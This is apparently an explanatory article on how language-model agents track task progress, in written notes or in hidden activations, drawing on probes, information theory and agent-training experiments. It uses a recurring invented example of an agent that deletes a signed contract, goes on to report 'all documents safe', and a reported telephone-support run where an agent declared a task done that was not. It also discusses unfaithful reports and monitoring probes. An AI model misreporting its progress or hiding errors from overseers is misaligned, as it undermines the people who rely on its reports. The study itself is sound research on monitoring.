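# Verbalised and latent representations of task progress in language-model agents

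## Task progress and where an agent can represent it

A language-model agent is a language model that receives a task and works in a loop, acting through a tool or a command, reading the result and acting again. Such agents edit code, operate websites and handle customer requests, and one task can take a long series of actions. During a task, the agent itself, or the people and software around it, may need to know how much of the work is done. An agent can represent this progress in the text it writes or in its activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes text. Verbalised progress is written down as a sentence, a checklist or a percentage. Latent progress is information in the activations, whether or not the model ever states it. Developers can train and inspect either kind, and researchers disagree about which deserves more trust.

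Part of the disagreement comes from the word "progress", which covers at least five different quantities.

### Five meanings of progress

In an invented example, an office manager asks an agent to close the file on a finished building project. The task has four requirements: put all the invoices in one folder, total them in a spreadsheet, add the signed contract to the folder, and email the accountant a link. The agent has taken 15 steps, and the run will end at step 20, though nobody knows that yet. The invoices are in the folder and the total is right. But at step 11, while clearing out what looked like duplicates, the agent deleted the only signed copy of the contract on the company's disk, and it has not noticed. An old email may still contain a copy. If someone restarted the agent from this point a hundred times, it would find that copy and finish the task properly in about ten runs.

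The coarsest measure of progress is the stage of the task's life cycle. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, ask agents to end each message with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but work left, or nothing left to do. The office agent has changed something and has work left, so it is at the third stage, as it was at step 2 and will be at step 19. Stages can also be finer and specific to the task. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, have the agent write a short description of its current stage, such as locating an object, and keep that description until it completes the stage.

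A second family of measures counts effort. Its standard definition comes from heuristic search, where a program looks for a path to a goal by generating candidate positions, called nodes, and following the ones that look closest to it. Thayer, Stern and Lelis (2012), in *Are We There Yet?*, define search progress as

Prog = Gen / (Gen + Rem\*)

where Gen is the number of nodes that the program has generated so far and Rem\* is the number it will still generate before it finishes. The denominator is therefore the total number of nodes generated. (Some later restatements count nodes expanded, meaning nodes whose successors the program has worked out, which is usually a smaller number.) With steps in place of nodes, the office agent stands at 15 / (15 + 5) = 0.75.

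Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, apply the formula to language models by counting the units of text written so far against those still to come. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same half-written solution can have a long or a short ending, and its "true" progress differs accordingly. They sampled eight endings from each of 3,000 half-written maths solutions. The progress values for one starting point differed from their average by 0.065 on a scale of 0 to 1 for the smallest model they tried and by 0.027 for the largest, and no predictor can remove that part of the error. Progress also depends on the unit counted. If the office agent's five remaining steps include a long email, it has done 75% of its steps but a smaller share of its writing.

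The same formula also includes the work remaining, Rem\*. Thayer and colleagues point out that if Gen is known, Rem\* can be converted to a share of the work done and back. The two measures are useful for different purposes, since an agent at step 15 of 20 and one at step 95 of 100 both have five steps left, but the first is 75% done and the second 95%. Rem\* is usually unknown until the search ends, so a progress bar has to rely on an estimate, which can be very wrong. In an example from Thayer and colleagues, the program badly underestimates the distance left after the first step of a ten-step path, and one of their own estimators then shows the search as half done.

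Counting subgoals avoids guesses about the future. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning with Vision-Language Models for Estimating Long-Horizon Embodied Task Progress*, who estimate progress from videos of household and everyday tasks, divide a task into n subtasks and give credit for the k that are complete, plus a part-credit for the current one:

p = 100 × (k/n + f/n)

where f is the fraction of the current subtask's time that has passed. They prefer this to plain elapsed time because it follows the structure of a long task better. The office agent has met two requirements of four and has done nothing useful on the third, so it scores 0.5. The weakness lies in how someone draws up the list. Split "total the invoices" into three smaller requirements and the same agent has met four of six, or 0.67, without doing any more work.

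The remaining measure is the probability of success. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, the expected final reward from the present point is called the value. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability of success, which is 0.1 for the office agent. This probability depends on the agent as well as the situation, since a more careful agent would check the old emails more often. Many training methods also discount later rewards, so the value depends on the time left too. If each further step reduces the reward by a tenth, five more steps reduce the value from 0.1 to about 0.06.

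Robotics researchers often use progress as a stand-in for value. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026) describe the recent literature as converging on this practice in *TOPReward*. It works reasonably well on recordings of successful runs, because both quantities rise towards 1. It fails for the office agent, which scores 0.75 on one measure and 0.1 on the other.

The gap widens if the run goes the likely way, with the agent failing to find the contract, emailing the link anyway and stopping.

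| Definition | At step 15 | At step 20, after failure | When the true value becomes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle stage | Begun, not finished | Begun, not finished | At once, from the state of the files |
| Share of computation spent | 0.75 | 1.0 | After the run ends |
| Subgoals completed | 0.5 | 0.75 | At once, given a check for each requirement |
| Work remaining | 5 steps | 0 steps | After the run ends |
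| Probability of success | 0.1 | 0 | Only as an estimate, from many reruns |

A model trained on the share of steps taken will thus learn to report 100% at the end of a failed run, and its developers will score that answer as perfect. Any later result about "progress" is about whatever quantity the developers treated as correct, which is called the progress label.

### ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

To compute labels, researchers need an environment whose true state they can check at every step. Much of this literature uses two text games for this.

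*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns simulated household chores into a text game. The agent reads a description of a room and an instruction, then replies with commands such as "go to", "take", "open" or "heat". In a sample from *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the agent is in a room with armchairs and coffee tables and must put a pillow in an armchair. There are six types of chore, with 3,553 training tasks and 134 test tasks set in rooms that do not occur in training. An agent succeeds or fails at each task, but the paper also reports partial credit. "Put a hot potato on the countertop" has three conditions: something has been heated, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. An agent that delivers a cold potato meets only the second condition and scores 0.33.

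*ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) is a larger and harder environment. It simulates a house and grounds with ten locations and up to 200 types of object, and has 30 tasks from the primary-school science curriculum. In one, the agent must find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity by wiring it into a circuit with a light bulb, and then put the fork in the right box. Each task has required subgoals and between 2 and 15 optional ones, such as turning on the stove. Meeting either kind raises a score that runs from 0 to 1.

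*State2State* (2026) converts that score to a reward of 1 if it is perfect and 0 otherwise. An agent that wires the circuit correctly but then runs out of steps gets credit for progress under the original scoring but no reward under this one.

Small models now do well on both games. Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, reached 97.0% on ALFWorld's unseen tasks and 75.2% on ScienceWorld's with a model of 7 billion parameters. A better way of tracking progress therefore has little room to raise the completion rate on ALFWorld. The runs are also short. The agent that Jiang and colleagues trained averaged 11.0 steps in ALFWorld and 12.5 in ScienceWorld. Results from these games are about keeping track of progress over roughly a dozen actions, and they may not extend to tasks that take a day.

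### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, each layer takes the vector at a position, computes an update that can draw on other positions in the text, and adds it to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

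A hidden state is the vector that a layer computes at one token position. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) writes it as h with one index for the position and one for the layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, or about 131,000 numbers per token. Each position can draw only on the text up to that point. Researchers often look first at the last position because it is the only one with access to all the text so far and because it determines the next token.

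The model computes its hidden states from the text in its context, so they are not a separate record of the task. This matters for designs that discard the history. Zhen and colleagues give their agent only the current subtask, the latest observation and a short written summary of progress. If neither the summary nor the latest observation mentions the deleted contract, the model has no record of the deletion when it computes its hidden states at the next step.

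Papers on agents often use "latent" for something outside the model. Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, study agents that operate phone apps. Their "latent state" includes which screen is open, what the last tap did and how far the task has got. They call this state latent because the agent gets only a patchy text description of the screen. The agent writes its estimates of the state in ordinary sentences. Jiang and colleagues likewise write of "latent environment states", and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues use "latent chains of thought" for reasoning that the model writes out. The environment state is the true condition of the world the agent works in. In the office example, the model's hidden states may represent the contract as safe even though it is missing from the environment.

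### Supervision and readout

Supervising a representation means changing the model so that the representation moves towards a chosen target. When the representation is text, this is ordinary fine-tuning. A developer adds progress statements to the training examples and adjusts the model's weights, its adjustable internal numbers, to make those statements more probable. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues did this by inserting a percentage after each passage of a worked maths solution.

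A hidden state has no words to copy, so the developer attaches a small predictor to it and trains against a number. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *KEEPER*, do this for agents that keep a written memory of past events. In one version the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = L_BC + λ · ℓ(r(h), y)

L_BC penalises the model for departing from the reference text. The added term trains a predictor r to output y, a reward-related number, from the hidden state h, where ℓ is the penalty for missing y and λ is the weight of that penalty. The predictor's error passes back through h into the model, so the model learns to produce hidden states from which y is easy to predict. The predictor is not used at run time and the agent still writes its memory in words, so a design can supervise activations and still rely on text.

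A readout gets information from a model without changing it. Two examples are asking the agent how far it has got and fitting a probe, a small predictor that recovers some quantity from the model's hidden states while the model's weights stay fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduces the term "probe" for simple classifiers that "do not affect the model training", and describes how to keep the probe's error signal from reaching the model.

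The same predictor on the same vector can therefore be supervision or a readout, depending on whether its error is used to update the model's weights. If a predictor works on a model that nobody trained to track progress, the model learned something related to progress on its own. Success after the developer trained the hidden state for that purpose mostly shows that the training worked.

### The same moment in four forms

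At step 15 the office agent might write: "Invoices filed and totalled. Next: add the contract." A note like this can record what is done, what comes next and any doubts. It can also omit things without the reader being able to tell, as this one does.

The agent might instead write "75%". A percentage is easy to score and display, but the reader can't tell from it which of the five quantities it measures. An agent that had learned to measure progress from requirements would write "50%" at the same moment, and both figures would be correct.

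The third form uses the model's output without letting it write freely. Chen and colleagues show a model a video of a robot at work together with the statement that the video completes a given instruction, and ask whether this is true. They record the log-probability of the answer "True":

r = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

This is the probability that the task *is complete*, not the share done or the chance that it will succeed. The office agent's task is not complete at step 15, so a well-calibrated model would put the probability near zero. The score produces a progress curve only because it tends to rise gradually as evidence of completion builds up. Each episode is rescaled so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest about 1. If the scores ran from −9 at the start to −1 at the end, and the current score is −3, the rescaled progress is (−3 + 9) / (−1 + 9) = 0.75. This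 calculation requires the finished episode, so someone watching live has only the −3. A failed run also reaches about 1 at its highest score, even though the task was never completed.

Within those limits, the method can work better than asking the model for a figure. On 497 successful robot episodes with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, its mean absolute error (the average gap between predicted and true progress) was 0.126. An earlier method, which asks the same model to write percentages for shuffled video frames, had an error of 0.392. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, on other data, the written percentages did better.

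The last form is the hidden state itself, with a linear probe to decode it:

p = w · h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the results". For a toy hidden state h = (2, −1, 0.5), with w = (0.3, 0.1, 0.2) and b = 0.15, the probe gives 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.75. To find w and b, a researcher collects hidden states from many runs, labels each with its progress, chooses the values that fit best and tests them on runs not used for fitting. To get a probability of success, researchers usually add a step that converts the raw score to a number between 0 and 1, so that −2.2 becomes 0.10.

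Several probes can be applied to the same hidden state. A probe fitted to steps taken might output 0.75, one fitted to requirements met might output 0.5, and one fitted to final outcomes might output 0.1 if the activations carry some trace of the deletion. Even a probe that fits well may be detecting something that merely rises along with progress, such as position in the text.

### Who uses the signal

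An agent is often the first to use its own progress report. Jiang and colleagues have the model write its current stage before it picks each action. The written stage is part of what they call a belief state, a summary of the past that should be enough to choose the next action. An error in the stage therefore directly affects what the agent does next.

Training algorithms use progress to decide which actions to reinforce. Zhen and colleagues attach predictors of value to the hidden state of the last token, so their agent has both a written progress summary and a latent estimate of value. Zhang and colleagues use the change in estimated progress from one moment to the next as the reward. Such an algorithm would reward the office agent for steps 12 to 15 if it measured progress by steps taken, but would have penalised the agent at step 11 if it measured progress by the probability of success.

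The software that runs the agent's loop also has to decide when to stop it. Wang and colleagues list many agent frameworks that let the model's own signals contribute to that decision. In one telephone-support run they recorded, the agent declared the task done and the software stopped, although the measured connection speed was 27.5 megabits per second and the task required at least 200. A stopping rule needs little more than the lifecycle stage, but it depends on the final stage being reported correctly.

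People want different things from a progress signal at different times. Someone waiting wants to know how much work remains. Thayer and colleagues note that this estimate also helps a user decide whether to interrupt a search or change the request. Someone responsible for the result needs the probability of success. If the office manager were told "75%", they would reasonably go to lunch, although looking for the contract would be more useful.

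### Readable, true and faithful

Researchers who call a progress signal interpretable may mean that a person can read it, that it is true, or that it is faithful. A signal can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose the office agent writes "Half done, all documents safe." Anyone can read that sentence, whereas a latent representation of 4,096 numbers needs a decoder. The sentence is true if it matches the state of the environment, so people can check it without looking inside the model. In this case, checking the disk shows that it is false. Bishop and colleagues had annotators go through 40 phone tasks step by step, and the annotators judged the agent's written progress summaries correct 87.4% of the time.

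A report is faithful if it matches the internal information that governs the model's behaviour. If the office agent's activations don't encode the deletion, its report "all documents safe" is false but faithful. If they do encode it, and the agent acts on this information by avoiding the contracts folder from then on, the same report is unfaithful. The disk is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the report with the information in the model's hidden states, or alter those states and see whether the agent's actions change.

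Choi and colleagues show that an agent's written memory can be readable but false. In one run that they followed claim by claim, the agent kept repeating a false statement in its memory after its own observations had contradicted it. A single run doesn't show how often this happens. They also distinguish between the information encoded in the hidden state, the content of the memory text and the agent's subsequent decisions, and they treat an improvement in one of these only as a reason to test the next.

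When a probe decodes a progress value of 0.75 from a model's activations, the value may be accurate, but the model may never use the information from which the probe computed it.

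## What theory says about words and vectors as carriers of progress

An agent rarely sees the whole environment state. It sees the result of its last command and has to infer the rest from what happened earlier. Theorists model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). At each step the agent takes an action, the environment state changes, and the agent receives a reward and an observation of only part of the new state. For the office agent, the environment state includes every file on the company's disk, while one observation might list the files in a single folder.

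An agent's history is the sequence of all its actions and observations. It grows with every step, so designers want to know how much of it the agent can discard and still choose equally good actions.

### What a summary has to predict

In *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022) call a summary of the history an information state if it meets two conditions. For any next action, it must give the same expected reward as the full history, and the same probabilities for the summary's next value. The second condition is hard to check directly, so they offer a stricter substitute, which requires that the agent can update the summary from the latest action and observation alone, and that the summary predicts the next observation as well as the full history does. They prove that an agent with an information state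 can do as well as one that remembers everything.

The full history and the textbook belief state, which lists the probability of every possible environment state, both trivially meet the conditions. Some problems need far less information. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine that wears out unseen between inspections. Its operator needs only the machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then.

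Research on language-model agents has adopted this idea. In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) treats an agent's memory as its belief state, which should stay within a limited budget while keeping whatever good decisions require. Jiang and colleagues' written belief state has the same purpose, and Choi and colleagues test how well agents' memories predict reward and the next state.

A progress percentage fails the conditions. Suppose that two office agents, A and B, have each met three of the four requirements, so both are at 75%. Agent A has only the email left to send. Agent B sent its email early and still has to total the invoices. Sending an email now earns A a reward of 1 and B nothing. A prediction based on "75%" alone has to be the same for both agents, so it is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A more accurate percentage wouldn't help, because 75% is already correct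 for both. The probability of success has the same problem, since it could easily be 0.9 in both cases. (A supervisor who only has to decide whether to let the run continue needs less than the agent does. The probability of success and the cost of the remaining work may be enough.)

Real summaries are never exact, so Subramanian and colleagues also define an approximate information state. It predicts the reward to within ε, and its predicted probabilities for its own next value differ from the true ones by at most δ. If these errors are the same at each of T remaining steps, an agent that plans with the summary loses at most

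2 × [T·ε + (T − 1)·ρ·δ]

compared with the best agent that uses the full history. The factor ρ converts an error in probabilities into an error in value. It is at most one half if estimated values stay between 0 and 1 and δ adds up the absolute differences in probability. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.02 and 20 steps to go, the limit is 2 × (0.20 + 0.19) = 0.78. That is a worst case, and many errors will concern facts that don't matter. But it does mean that a summary that is nearly right at every step comes with almost no guarantee over a long task.

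Repeated summarising can make this worse. In Du's example, an early instruction never to call the production database directly might remain after one round of compression but be gone by the third.

### What text loses

The main theoretical argument for latent progress starts from the data-processing inequality. Let Y be some fact about the past, such as whether the agent deleted the contract. Let H be the model's hidden states and T the text that it generates from them. Mutual information, written I(H; Y), measures in bits how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about Y. Computing on data can't increase it, and picking words at random adds only noise, so

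I(T; Y) ≤ I(H; Y)

Text sampled from the hidden states contains no more about the past than the hidden states did, and often less. According to *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems in which models exchange vectors instead of messages, a model that picks a single word discards the alternatives, their relative probabilities and its uncertainty.

This holds only if H includes the hidden states at every position. While the model writes a twenty-word note, it keeps drawing on what it computed for earlier text. A probe on a single position's vector lacks that access, so the inequality doesn't guarantee that the vector contains everything in the note.

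The inequality also applies one stage earlier. The model computes its hidden states from the transcript, so they can't contain more about the environment than the transcript does. If the disk failed overnight and no command has touched it since, no vector in the model can contain information about the failure. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for almost any setting of the weights, two different texts give different vectors at the last position, so hidden states needn't contain less than the transcript either. They found no two texts with the same vector in billions of comparisons on six models. They also recover the exact text from the hidden states at all positions by trying vocabulary tokens at each position until the computed vector matches.

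So the data-processing inequality favours hidden states over a short note, but in principle they only tie with a full log of the run.

### Counting the bits

The size of the gap depends on what the agent has to represent. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits. The table compares some upper limits with the space that different kinds of progress information need. The two rows about objects use ScienceWorld's 200 objects and ten locations.

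| Item | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a whole-number percentage | log₂ 101 | 6.7 |
| Most that a 20-token note can hold | 20 × log₂ 128,000 | 339 |
| Needed for the location of every object | 200 × log₂ 10 | 664 |
| Needed for the chance of each object being in each location, in whole percentages | 200 × 42 | about 8,400 |
| Most that one vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold | 4,096 × 16 | 65,536 |

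A vector's extra capacity doesn't help when progress is a single number, because even one token can carry more than twice the information that a percentage needs. Vectors could have a real advantage in representing structured state. A note of 20 tokens can't give the locations of 200 objects, and a full set of probabilities would take about 500 tokens under perfect coding and far more in English. However, an agent can write a longer note, as Liu concedes, and most tasks depend on only a few objects.

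The same calculation also limits Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem. There are more possible texts of 3,863 tokens than possible values of such a vector, so some of those texts must produce the same vector. Their proof assumes exact arithmetic, and they name rounding to fewer digits as an exception.

Models also use only a fraction of this capacity. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) froze a model and adjusted one input vector until the model could reproduce a chosen text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, this worked for book passages of up to 1,568 tokens, with over 99% of tokens correct. For random words, the maximum was 792 tokens. In both cases the vector supplied between 4,500 and 4,900 bits, or about 7% of its theoretical capacity. The researchers searched for a separate vector for each text.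 Ordinary compression methods compute the vectors directly and rarely get beyond ten tokens per vector without losing information.

### Information that a reader can use

A file of encrypted messages contains everything that the original messages did, but it is useless to someone without the key. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use this example to motivate a measure that depends on the reader. Let V be the set of predictors that the reader is able to use. The usable information from X about Y is

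I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that any predictor in V achieves without seeing X, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest when it does see X. If V includes every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors of a suitable form, it is a rescaled version of R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. An R² score for a linear probe is thus a measure of what a linear reader can get out of the hidden state.

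An example shows how far the two quantities can differ. An agent is equally likely to have switched a file between two folders at step 4, step 9, both or neither. Its hidden state has one number for each step, which is 1 if the agent moved the file then and 0 if it didn't. The file is in the second folder if exactly one of the numbers is 1, so the hidden state determines where the file is, which is one bit of information. But no weighted sum of the two numbers separates the cases, so a linear probe does no better than guessing and its usable information is zero. A probe with one extra layer could recover the bit, as could anyone who read the sentence "The file is in the second folder."

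Computation can increase usable information, for example by decrypting a message, even though it can't increase mutual information. *Data Checklist*, a 2024 paper on testing datasets, points out that this doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, because the computation only makes existing information easier to use. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* about mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without receiving new data.

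The hidden states contain at least as much total information as the text, but a person without tools can use almost none of it, compared with perhaps nearly all of the information in the text. A developer with a trained decoder can use some of the information in the hidden states. The relevant comparison is therefore between what people can use in the text and what the decoder can use in the hidden states.

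Suppose that the contract is missing in half of all runs, so knowing whether it is missing provides one bit of information. People who read the agents' notes judge this correctly 90% of the time, and a probe does so 80% of the time. Both are equally likely to err whether the contract is missing or present. Readers then get 0.53 bits of usable information from the notes, and the probe extracts 0.28 bits from the hidden states. The hidden states may still contain the full bit, in which case a better probe could extract more than readers get from the notes.

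The probe may still be worth using alongside the notes if it catches cases they omit. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes conditional usable information, which is what a reader can get from one source beyond what another already provides. For a monitoring team that already reads the notes, measuring that additional information is a better test of a probe than its accuracy alone.

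A more powerful decoder isn't always better evidence of what the model has computed, though. Since hidden states nearly always identify the transcript, a strong enough decoder could in principle reconstruct the transcript and work out the progress itself. Its answers might be useful to a supervisor, but they wouldn't show that the agent's model had computed the progress. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, although they miss information in a more complicated form.

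### What writing adds

Text has another advantage that a count of bits leaves out: the model can do further work on what it has written. A transformer, the standard kind of language model, has a fixed number of layers. If it works out at layer 20 that the contract is missing, only the layers above 20 can use that result at later positions. If the model writes "contract missing", the words enter at the first layer, and every layer can use them from then on.

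*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formally describes how written steps let a transformer carry out more operations in sequence. The number depends on the model's depth when it writes no steps, and rises to T when it writes T steps. In experiments on three tasks that theorists think require long chains of operations, transformers that wrote no steps needed great depth or failed. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that a transformer with unlimited written steps can simulate any computer program. In the typical proof, the model writes down the simulated program's state and memory as it goes, which amounts to a running record of progress.

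A bare percentage is only a few tokens long, so writing one adds little to what a transformer can compute. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer that writes intermediate steps still can't solve some basic problems if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. One such problem is deciding whether a path connects two points in a directed network.

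The benefit also comes from feeding results back into the model, and those results don't have to be in words. Some experimental models take their own hidden state as the next input. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) proves that such models can do parallel computations more efficiently than models that write out their steps in sequence. In an ordinary agent, later layers can attend to earlier hidden states while the text stays in context, but only what the agent writes passes through the whole network again.

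### When the note is all that remains

In *ABBEL*, Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) study agents that carry only text from one step to the next. Their system calls the model twice at each step. In the first call, the model receives its previous belief, its last action and the resulting observation, and writes a new belief. In the second, it receives only the task instructions and the new belief, and chooses an action. The system then drops the old observations. In the word game Wordle, for example, the belief might list the letters the agent has ruled out.

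One comparison of written beliefs with the full history covered five settings, from code-breaking to customer service, with 40 tasks in each. With written beliefs, success rates fell by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The beliefs left things out, drew wrong conclusions from new observations or recorded events that had never happened, and the errors passed from one belief to the next. A contradictory observation sometimes led the model to correct itself, but by then it had wasted turns. These models date from late 2024 and early 2025, and the fall was smallest for the best of them.

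DeepSeek R1 also wrote 62% less reasoning when choosing an action, at equal performance, because it no longer had to work out the situation from the whole history each time.

Rewarding accurate written beliefs during training improved a model's play in a code-breaking game. Lidayan and colleagues computed which symbols were still possible at each position and rewarded a written belief only if it matched that result exactly. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way made 9.0 wrong guesses per game on average, compared with 9.7 for a model trained with the full history and 10.8 for one that kept written beliefs without this extra reward.

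Few tasks have such an exact check, so for a programming task they rewarded beliefs from which the model could reconstruct the latest observation. The share of tests passed rose from 45.5% to 47.9%, compared with 51.9% with the full history. However, an information state is defined by its ability to predict reward and what comes next, not to reconstruct the past. Rewarding reconstruction also encourages the model to keep details that no later decision will need, and the trained beliefs did become longer.

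This design guarantees faithfulness in one respect, because between steps, information about the past can reach the next action only through the written belief. If the office agent's belief doesn't mention the deleted contract in any form, the agent can't act on the deletion at the next step or carry it forward in its activations. A human reader could still miss some of the information in the belief, because a model could in principle encode a fact in its choice of words.

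The belief can still be false, and the agent may ignore parts of it. It can also be unfaithful when the model writes it. During that call, the observation showing the deletion is still in the model's context, so its hidden states may encode the deletion while it writes "all documents safe". By the next call the observation is gone and the model has only that sentence to rely on, so the same words are still false but now faithful.

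Lidayan and colleagues also tested agents that write beliefs but can still see the full history. The guarantee does not hold for these agents, because they can act on information in the history that their beliefs leave out.

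## Experiments that train agents to write down their progress

Training an agent to write about its progress can help in two ways. The text can carry information from one step to the next, like the written beliefs in Lidayan and colleagues' experiments. The progress labels can also help before the agent runs, by identifying which recorded actions are worth copying in training. Most experiments report a single success rate that combines the two effects. An ablation study, which adds or removes parts of a method one at a time, can separate them. Jiang and colleagues ran one for PABU (Progress-Aware Belief Update), their February 2026 method.

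### How PABU turns successful runs into labels

PABU starts from recordings of successful runs in eight environments. It first marks the critical actions, those without which the run would have failed. For ALFWorld, a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, receives the goal and the whole run and lists the key steps with a subgoal for each. Its prompt includes a worked example in which the agent has to put two books in a bed, and the action "take book 3 from desk 1" has the progress label "take the book (1 of 2)". Other labels mark the observations that the agent will need again later.

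Progress labels differ in other environments. In a maze, progress is the distance to the goal, which measures remaining work. In ScienceWorld, it comes from the game's score and from milestones such as a successful measurement. The word game Wordle has no progress label. PABU's overall success rate therefore doesn't test any single definition of progress.

The trained agent no longer reads its full history. It reads a belief state with five parts:

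b = [q, p, A_tried, A_available, O_saved]

Here q is the user's request, p is the current progress sentence, A_tried lists the actions already tried at this stage, A_available lists the actions now possible, and O_saved holds the observations the agent chose to keep. The agent also always sees the latest observation. With only the progress sentence, an agent that has just opened an empty drawer would still read "find the book" and might open the same drawer again.

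At each step, the model writes a single output in which it decides whether to keep the last observation, states its current progress, and then chooses an action. The order is fixed, so the action can depend on the progress sentence.

The training loss covers all three decisions:

L = − Σ_critical log P(l, p, a | b) − Σ_other log P(l, p, ã | b)

The label l indicates whether to keep the observation, and a is the recorded action. Minimising L makes the labelled decisions more probable given the belief b. The second sum covers the actions that were not critical, and uses ã, the next critical action in the run, in place of the recorded action.

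Suppose a recorded agent opened two empty drawers before going to the desk and finding the book. At both drawers, the training target becomes "go to desk 1". That target relies on hindsight, because the recorded agent did not yet know where the book was. Training on it can teach a model where books usually are, but the model would still have to search if the book were somewhere unusual.

### Where PABU's gain comes from

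With an 8-billion-parameter model, PABU completed 81.0% of tasks across the eight environments. ATLAS, the best earlier method trained on the same collection of runs, completed 65.4%. PABU took an average of 9.5 steps per task, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, another earlier method.

Much of the improvement is in ScienceWorld, where PABU reached 85.5% and ATLAS 42.0%. On ALFWorld the two were close, at 86.5% and 84.5%, and AgentEvol did slightly better than both, at 88.0%. PABU did worse than ATLAS at looking up weather data (35% against 60%) and film data (75% against 90%). The unweighted average of the eight success rates is 69.7% for PABU and 62.2% for ATLAS, so the overall figures evidently weight the environments unequally.

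For the ablation, Jiang and colleagues trained four versions of a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on ALFWorld alone.

| What the agent reads | Actions it learns to take | Success | Steps | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All recorded actions | 48.5% | 14.5 | 1.67 million |
| Full history | Critical actions only | 80.5% | 11.9 | 1.39 million |
| Full history | Critical actions, which also replace the others | 84.5% | 8.2 | 1.02 million |
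| PABU's belief state | Critical actions, which also replace the others | 90.0% | 8.1 | 0.50 million |

Success rose by 41.5 points in total. Dropping the actions that made no progress accounts for 32 of those points, even though it left fewer than half as many training examples. Replacing those actions instead of dropping them added another 4 points. So 36 points came from using progress to choose the training data, and an agent could have gained them without writing progress sentences.

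The other 5.5 points came with the belief state, but they can't all be credited to the progress sentence either, because the last version also removes the full history and adds the lists of tried and available actions. None of the four versions has those lists without the progress sentence. The clearest benefit of the belief state is that the agent reads half as much text as in the previous version, although it writes about 70% more.

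A test by other researchers suggests that written stages can overfit to one kind of task. In *Agent-BRACE*, Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained PABU on one type of text game, Quest, and also tested it on a cooking game. With a 4-billion-parameter model, PABU won 82.2% of Quest games, compared with 74.0% for a model trained by reinforcement learning to output actions directly. On the cooking game, PABU won only 32.5%, compared with 75.5% for the directly acting model and 69.5% for the same model with no training.

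This comparison comes from Singh and colleagues, who developed a rival method. The directly acting model learned from its own attempts, whereas PABU is designed to learn from recordings, so the poor transfer may have more to do with the training data than with writing down progress. Singh and colleagues' agent writes separate claims about the world and marks each on a scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", which keeps some of the uncertainty that an ordinary summary loses. It won 69.0% of the cooking games, fewer than the model that wrote no beliefs.

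### A summary in place of the history

Zhen and colleagues make their agent depend even more on its progress text. In their method, STEP-HRL (April 2026), one set of weights has three roles. A planner sets a subtask, an actor chooses commands, and a progress writer updates a summary after every command:

p_t ~ π( · | g, a_{t−1}, o_t, p_{t−1})

The model π writes the new summary p_t from the subtask g, the last action a_{t−1}, the resulting observation o_t and the previous summary p_{t−1}. The summary is empty at the start of each subtask, and its final version goes to the planner.

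In a run where the agent has to boil water, the summary after the first pick-up is "Thermometer obtained." Two actions later it is "Metal pot obtained; thermometer already in inventory." The writer has to mention the thermometer again because the actor isn't given the history. Choi and colleagues found that the writer can also repeat false statements from earlier summaries.

The model learns to write these summaries from examples that a DeepSeek model wrote for expert runs under detailed rules. For ALFWorld, the DeepSeek model had to copy object names exactly and was not allowed to infer facts that the game had not stated. While the agent was looking for something, the summary had to list the places already checked without success.

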